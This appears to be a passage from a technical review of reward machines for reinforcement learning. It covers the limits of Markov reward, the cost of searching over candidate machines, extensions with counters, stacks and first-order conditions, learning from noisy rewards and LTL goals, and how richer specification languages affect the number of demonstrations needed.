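*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories. It proves that, under each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. All four directions are acceptable, but the current cell doesn't show which one the agent has been using.

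A smaller example shows why. A robot alternates between two rooms, and in each room it presses a red or a green button. The buttons do not affect its movement. The robot may press red in the first room and green in the second, or the reverse, but it must not press the same colour in both. With a Markov reward, a policy's value is the value of its choice in the first room plus the value of its choice in the second. Therefore

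V(red, green) + V(green, red) = V(red, red) + V(green, green),

because both sides contain the same four terms. If each acceptable policy were worth more than each unacceptable one, the left side would be larger. No Markov reward can achieve this. A reward machine with three nodes can, by recording the last button and paying 1 whenever the next one differs.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

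If rewards can take any real value, a linear program can find a Markov reward for a task, or determine that none exists, in polynomial time. If rewards must come from a finite list, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This result concerns designing a reward for an already specified task, not inferring one from behaviour, but it shows that limiting rewards to a few values, as Topper and colleagues did, does not necessarily make a problem easier.

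Even a reward with memory cannot express some preferences. Suppose one policy always leads to outcome X, another always leads to Y, and a third leads to each half the time. A cautious user might rank the third policy below both others because its result is unpredictable. Neither a reward machine nor a program can express that ranking, because any reward based on trajectories gives the third policy the average value of the other two. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express risk-sensitive tasks like this one, multi-objective tasks, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does.

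### How many machines there are

Inferring a whole reward machine means filling two tables, one for the next node and one for the reward. With n nodes, m labels and g possible rewards, each table has nm entries, so the number of machines is

(n × g)^(nm).

There are 6⁹, or about 10 million, possible reward machines with three nodes, three labels and two rewards, and 12¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁷, with four nodes, four labels and three rewards. At a millisecond per machine, checking them all would take under three hours in the smaller case and almost six million years in the larger one.

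These counts include duplicates. Renaming the nodes other than the initial one doesn't change what a machine does, so most machines appear twice in the smaller count and six times in the larger. Xu and colleagues also point out that two machines may differ only on label sequences that the environment never produces. Removing both kinds of duplicates still leaves far too many candidates to check one by one.

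Comparing candidates with one another takes even more computation. The specification search that Vazquez-Chanlatte's group published in 2017 requires determining, for every pair of candidates, whether one implies the other, which means about 430,000 pairs for its 930 candidates. Topper and colleagues had millions of candidates even on small grids, and therefore trillions of pairs. They estimated that the comparisons would take weeks or months.

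Having many candidate machines is mainly a computational problem, because the amount of data needed to tell them apart grows much more slowly than their number. If each observed choice ruled out half of the remaining machines, 24 choices would be enough for the smaller case and 58 for the larger. Real choices often rule out fewer, since an expert crossing an empty room would act the same way under many machines.

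Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest automaton consistent with examples of accepted and rejected sequences. This result concerns the worst case, and constraint solvers do find small machines such as the patrol machine. In 1987, Angluin showed that queries make the problem much easier. In her algorithm L*, which Memarian and colleagues used, a teacher answers each wrong proposal with a counterexample. The work grows polynomially with the number of nodes, the number of labels and the length of the longest counterexample, and an automaton with n nodes takes at most n proposals.

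The difference comes from whether the learner can choose its examples. Two nodes may react differently to only one sequence of labels. A fixed dataset may not include that sequence, but L* can query it. Demonstrations are less informative than Gold's examples because they show what the expert chose but not which other sequences would have failed.

### A planning problem for every candidate

Checking an automaton against a list of accepted sequences only requires running it. Scoring a reward machine against an expert's choices also requires planning in the product of the machine and the environment, because the Boltzmann model needs Q-values. Changing a single reward at the last node can change the Q-values of every earlier action.

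The product of a four-node reward machine and a grid with 100 cells and four actions has 1,600 Q-values. With γ = 0.99, reducing the initial error a hundredfold takes about 460 rounds of updating all of them, or roughly 730,000 updates per candidate machine. Topper and colleagues tried 10,000 candidates in each of three runs on their hardest task, which would take about 22 billion updates at this rate. They suggest estimating Q-values only for the situations in the demonstrations, which could save much of this work.

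Shehab and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by inferring the structure from differences in the expert's behaviour and fitting rewards only at the end. Zhou and Li avoid it by training one policy alongside the inference. Their sampler compares each candidate's rewards with the output of the network f, so scoring 16 sets of hole values takes only arithmetic on recorded trajectories. Avoiding repeated planning matters most for symbolic machines, whose products are too large for exact planning.

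### Counters and stacks enlarge the product

If each of k counters can take C values, the product has

|S| × n × C^k

states. With 100 cells, two nodes and 100 values per counter, that is 200 states without a counter, 20,000 with one and two million with two. A counter shortens the description of a task but doesn't make planning easier. An ordinary machine that counted to 100 with separate nodes would have a product of about the same size as the machine with one counter.

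A stack can be worse, because it stores a list of symbols, which the machine can add or remove only at the top. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, used a stack for a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and return by the same route. The machine stores each move on the way in and removes it when the agent makes the opposite move on the way out. For routes of up to 20 moves in four directions, the stack can have about 1.5 trillion different contents.

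On the way back, the agent's next move depends only on the top symbol of the stack, so the policy needs to distinguish just five cases: four directions and an empty stack. Agents that saw only the top symbol learned the task on grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while agents that saw the whole stack learned it only on the 5 × 5 grid.

Counters can also store the route as a base-4 number, but their values then grow exponentially with the route's length. With this machine, an agent using ordinary Q-learning succeeded only in the smallest maze, and one that added counterfactual updates never succeeded. Varricchione and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for some tasks. Any counting machine that reads n binary symbols and must later match them in reverse needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ combinations of counter values. Several counters can express everything that one stack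 can, so greater expressive power can come with worse learning.

An agent that sees only the top of the stack can also miss useful information. In a delivery task with several shops of each type, agents trained with a hierarchical method learned faster when they saw the next two destinations instead of one, at least when they trained on the full eight deliveries. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that seeing the second destination helped the agents plan which shop to visit first. But with ordinary Q-learning, the agent that saw only one destination did best, and the agent that saw two did not learn the task in the time available. Varricchione and colleagues also give a procedure for checking whether the top k symbols are enough, but it requires solving the product with the whole stack, up to a maximum height, which is the computation that a restricted view is meant to avoid.

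*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses specifications that are closer to full programs. They can store a number that the agent observes and use it later in an if-then rule. In one test, a cell showed a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent had to visit B and C, then D exactly N times. Agents with the new specification learned the task for every N. Agents with counting automata failed when N was above 3, but only because the researchers had written those automata for numbers up to 3.

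Donnelly and colleagues also compared specification lengths. In their task, the agent sees A some number of times, then B, and must go to C if it saw A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. Their specification has the same length for every M, while an ordinary reward machine needs about M branches. Under Bester and colleagues' definition, a counting automaton can also use the same few nodes for every M, although Donnelly and colleagues say it needs M branches. The automaton can set a counter to M at the start, subtract 1 for each A until the counter reaches zero, and test for zero when B appears.

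Stored values can make the product infinite, and tabular Q-learning then loses its convergence guarantee. Donnelly and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on tasks with finitely many cases. All of these studies of counters, stacks and stored values give the agent a finished specification, so they show how well agents learn from such rewards but not how to infer the rewards from an expert.

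### Machines that refer to kinds of objects

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) introduces first-order reward machines. The conditions on an ordinary reward machine's transitions refer to particular events, such as "at checkpoint 4". In a first-order machine, they can also refer to groups of objects, as in "at any blue checkpoint" or "has visited all yellow checkpoints".

This can make a machine much shorter. An ordinary machine that checks whether an agent has visited all yellow checkpoints, in any order, needs a node for every set of checkpoints the agent may have visited so far. Two checkpoints need four nodes, and six need 64. A first-order machine handles either case with a single condition. The planning problem does not shrink in the same way, because the agent still needs to know which checkpoints it has visited, and it receives a yes-or-no indicator for each.

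Ardon and colleagues' method learns machines from recorded attempts, including whether each attempt succeeded. They compared it with a learner of ordinary machines on three tasks:

| Task | Ordinary machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visit both yellow checkpoints, then the goal | More nodes | Both learners found a correct machine; the first-order agent trained faster |
| Visit any green checkpoint except one, then the goal, avoiding lava | Same number of nodes | Similar performance |
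| Visit any blue checkpoint, both yellow ones, checkpoint 7, then the goal | Two more nodes, twice as many transitions | Only the first-order learner found a correct machine |

The ordinary learner ran out of time on the last task, and Ardon and colleagues' formulas for the number of candidate rules suggest why. The ordinary machine has eight nodes, including those for success and failure, and needs two alternative conditions between some of them. With 13 possible events, its learner has to choose among 2,184 rules. The first-order machine has six nodes and needs no alternatives. Its richer language allows 50 possible conditions per transition instead of 26, but the smaller machine leaves only 1,000 rules in total, which makes it easier to find.

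Learned machines also transferred to grids with four or six yellow checkpoints, where an ordinary machine for two named checkpoints would be wrong. Reusing the learned machine and its policies sped up training considerably on these grids.

### Learning from noisy rewards

A stochastic reward machine gives a probability distribution over rewards at each transition instead of a fixed number. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, use the example of an agent that mines ore and sells it at a fluctuating price. A method that tries to match every observed reward exactly fails on such rewards. If the same sequence of events yields a reward of 0.95 once and 1.04 another time, no ordinary machine fits both. In other cases, the learner keeps adding nodes to explain the noise.

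Their method accepts any reward within a known distance ε of a transition's average. It assumes that the noise does not hide the difference between two transitions. For example, it cannot handle one transition with rewards spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 and another with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a reward of 0.15 could come from either. In two case studies, it did better than methods that ignore noise.

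If the expert maximises expected return, noise in the reward does not affect inference from demonstrations. Two machines with the same average reward at every transition have the same optimal policies and Q-values, so the expert's choices can reveal only the averages, which an ordinary reward machine can represent.

### Goals without a deadline

Linear temporal logic (LTL) usually describes behaviour that goes on forever. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked when an agent can be guaranteed to learn, with high probability, a policy that is close to optimal for a given formula, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the environment and the required accuracy. They proved that this is possible in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has satisfied the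 formula. "Eventually reach the goal" and "never touch lava" both fail to meet this condition.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Until one of these events happens, the agent cannot tell the actions apart. Choosing correctly means reaching the goal with certainty in the long run, and choosing wrongly means never reaching it. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent needs at least

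log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples when p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

Discounting avoids this problem by making distant success nearly worthless. With γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 1 and p at one in a million, even the right action has a value of only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. An agent can therefore learn a discounted reward machine with a guarantee, but the guarantee gives little information about whether the agent will eventually reach the goal.

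A step limit also removes the difficulty. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is learnable because 100 steps are enough to tell whether the agent succeeded. But such limits are tedious to write in temporal logic. Yang and colleagues note that "this condition holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 parts, whereas a machine with a counter needs only a few nodes. Knowing the smallest transition probability in the environment gets around their result too, because it limits how long the agent might have to wait. All of this concerns learning to satisfy a known formula, but inferring an unknown one also requires a search over candidates.

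### What makes the search manageable

Fixing the nodes and transitions shrinks the search space the most. In the example with 1.8 × 10¹⁷ machines, only the rewards remain unknown, which leaves 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possibilities. If an engineer also sets most rewards to zero and leaves eight holes, as in KeyCorridor, three possible values per hole give 6,561 combinations. But the algorithm then cannot discover a stage that the engineer forgot. A machine with no node for "wet" cannot represent that the agent must dry off before recharging, however clearly the expert demonstrates it.

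Templates leave the structure open but restrict the form of each condition. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* lets a user supply either complete formulas or templates with unknown numbers. Its narrower machines read the environment state directly, so a template might say that the agent's horizontal position lies between a and b. The algorithm looks for numbers and a structure that reproduce the observed rewards. This replaces a hand-written detector for each room, but a template for rectangles cannot describe a round area in one condition. In a continuous space, finite data also cannot determine the exact boundaries. If the agent has earned a reward at position 3.4 but not at 3.2, any boundary between them fits.

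A prior that favours simple machines determines how much evidence a complicated machine needs. Under Topper and colleagues' prior, for example, one extra non-zero reward can make a machine three times less probable. A single choice by the expert offsets this if the complicated machine predicts it with probability 0.9 and the simple one with probability 0.3. But a rule that the expert seldom needs to follow may never get that evidence. Because such a prior usually excludes no candidates, it helps a search only by guiding where to look.

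Constraints reduce the number of candidates. Shehab and colleagues, for example, require that repeating a label leaves the node unchanged. With four nodes, a label can move the machine in 4⁴ = 256 ways, and 41 of these obey the rule. For four labels, the rule reduces the number of possible transition tables from 4.3 billion to 2.8 million. But it also excludes every task in which duration matters, such as staying in a room for three steps. In Zhou and Li's machine, fixing the signs of eight values leaves one of 256 possible sign combinations, but the reward is then wrong for an expert whose preferences have a different sign.

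Queries can provide evidence that demonstrations may never contain. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery. The planner's records can never show whether lateness on that route persists, but sending one shipment right after a late delivery would test it. For two models with about a million combined states, their algorithm took 4.65 seconds to show that no such test existed. Queries can't be made with old recordings alone, because somebody has to carry out the test. L* also assumes correct answers, so a teacher who makes mistakes can lead it to a wrong automaton.

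### Whether a richer language needs more demonstrations

A richer language contains more candidates, so it requires more demonstrations if every candidate starts with the same probability. It doesn't necessarily require more if the inference favours short descriptions, because the number needed then depends on how briefly the language can describe the actual task.

Suppose an agent must visit six yellow checkpoints in any order before going to the goal. An ordinary reward machine for this task has 192 transitions between the 64 sets of visited checkpoints. Sixty of these lead from three visited checkpoints to four, and each demonstration uses only one of them, so the expert would have to give at least 60 demonstrations to show every transition. A first-order machine needs one condition for the same task, and a few demonstrations can support it. The main alternative explanation for the demonstrations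 is that the order of some checkpoints matters. If the expert picks the order at random, there is at most a 3% chance that some pair of checkpoints appears in the same order in all of ten demonstrations.

The saving depends on how the demonstrations vary. If all ten use one layout, they cannot distinguish "all yellow checkpoints" from a list of the same six checkpoints by number. A preference for short descriptions favours the general rule, but that rule could be wrong. Only a demonstration on a layout with different yellow checkpoints would show which description is correct.

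When the richer language does not shorten the description, the learner needs more data, but perhaps not much more. If each transition has 50 possible conditions instead of 26, one more observation per transition is enough, provided it rules out half of the options. This is consistent with the results on Ardon and colleagues' task with the green checkpoints, where both machines had the same number of nodes and both learners did about equally well.

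The most expressive languages are the easiest to overfit with, because a program can store the demonstrated trajectories and reward an agent only for repeating them. Such a program fits any set of demonstrations perfectly but is useless in a new layout. A strong preference for short programs makes it improbable when there are many demonstrations, but with only one or two, storing them may take less code than describing the task. Zhou and Li's method avoids this problem because the engineer has already written everything except a few numbers.

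A richer language therefore does not always need more demonstrations, but experiments have yet to measure how many it can save. Ardon and colleagues gave their learner the outcome of each attempt and measured training speed and whether the search finished in time. Zhou and Li used one of the most expressive languages in the table and needed as few as one demonstration, but fixed far more of the answer in advance than the methods that infer whole machines. A direct test would run the same inference method on the same demonstrations in two languages, without fixing the structure beforehand in either.
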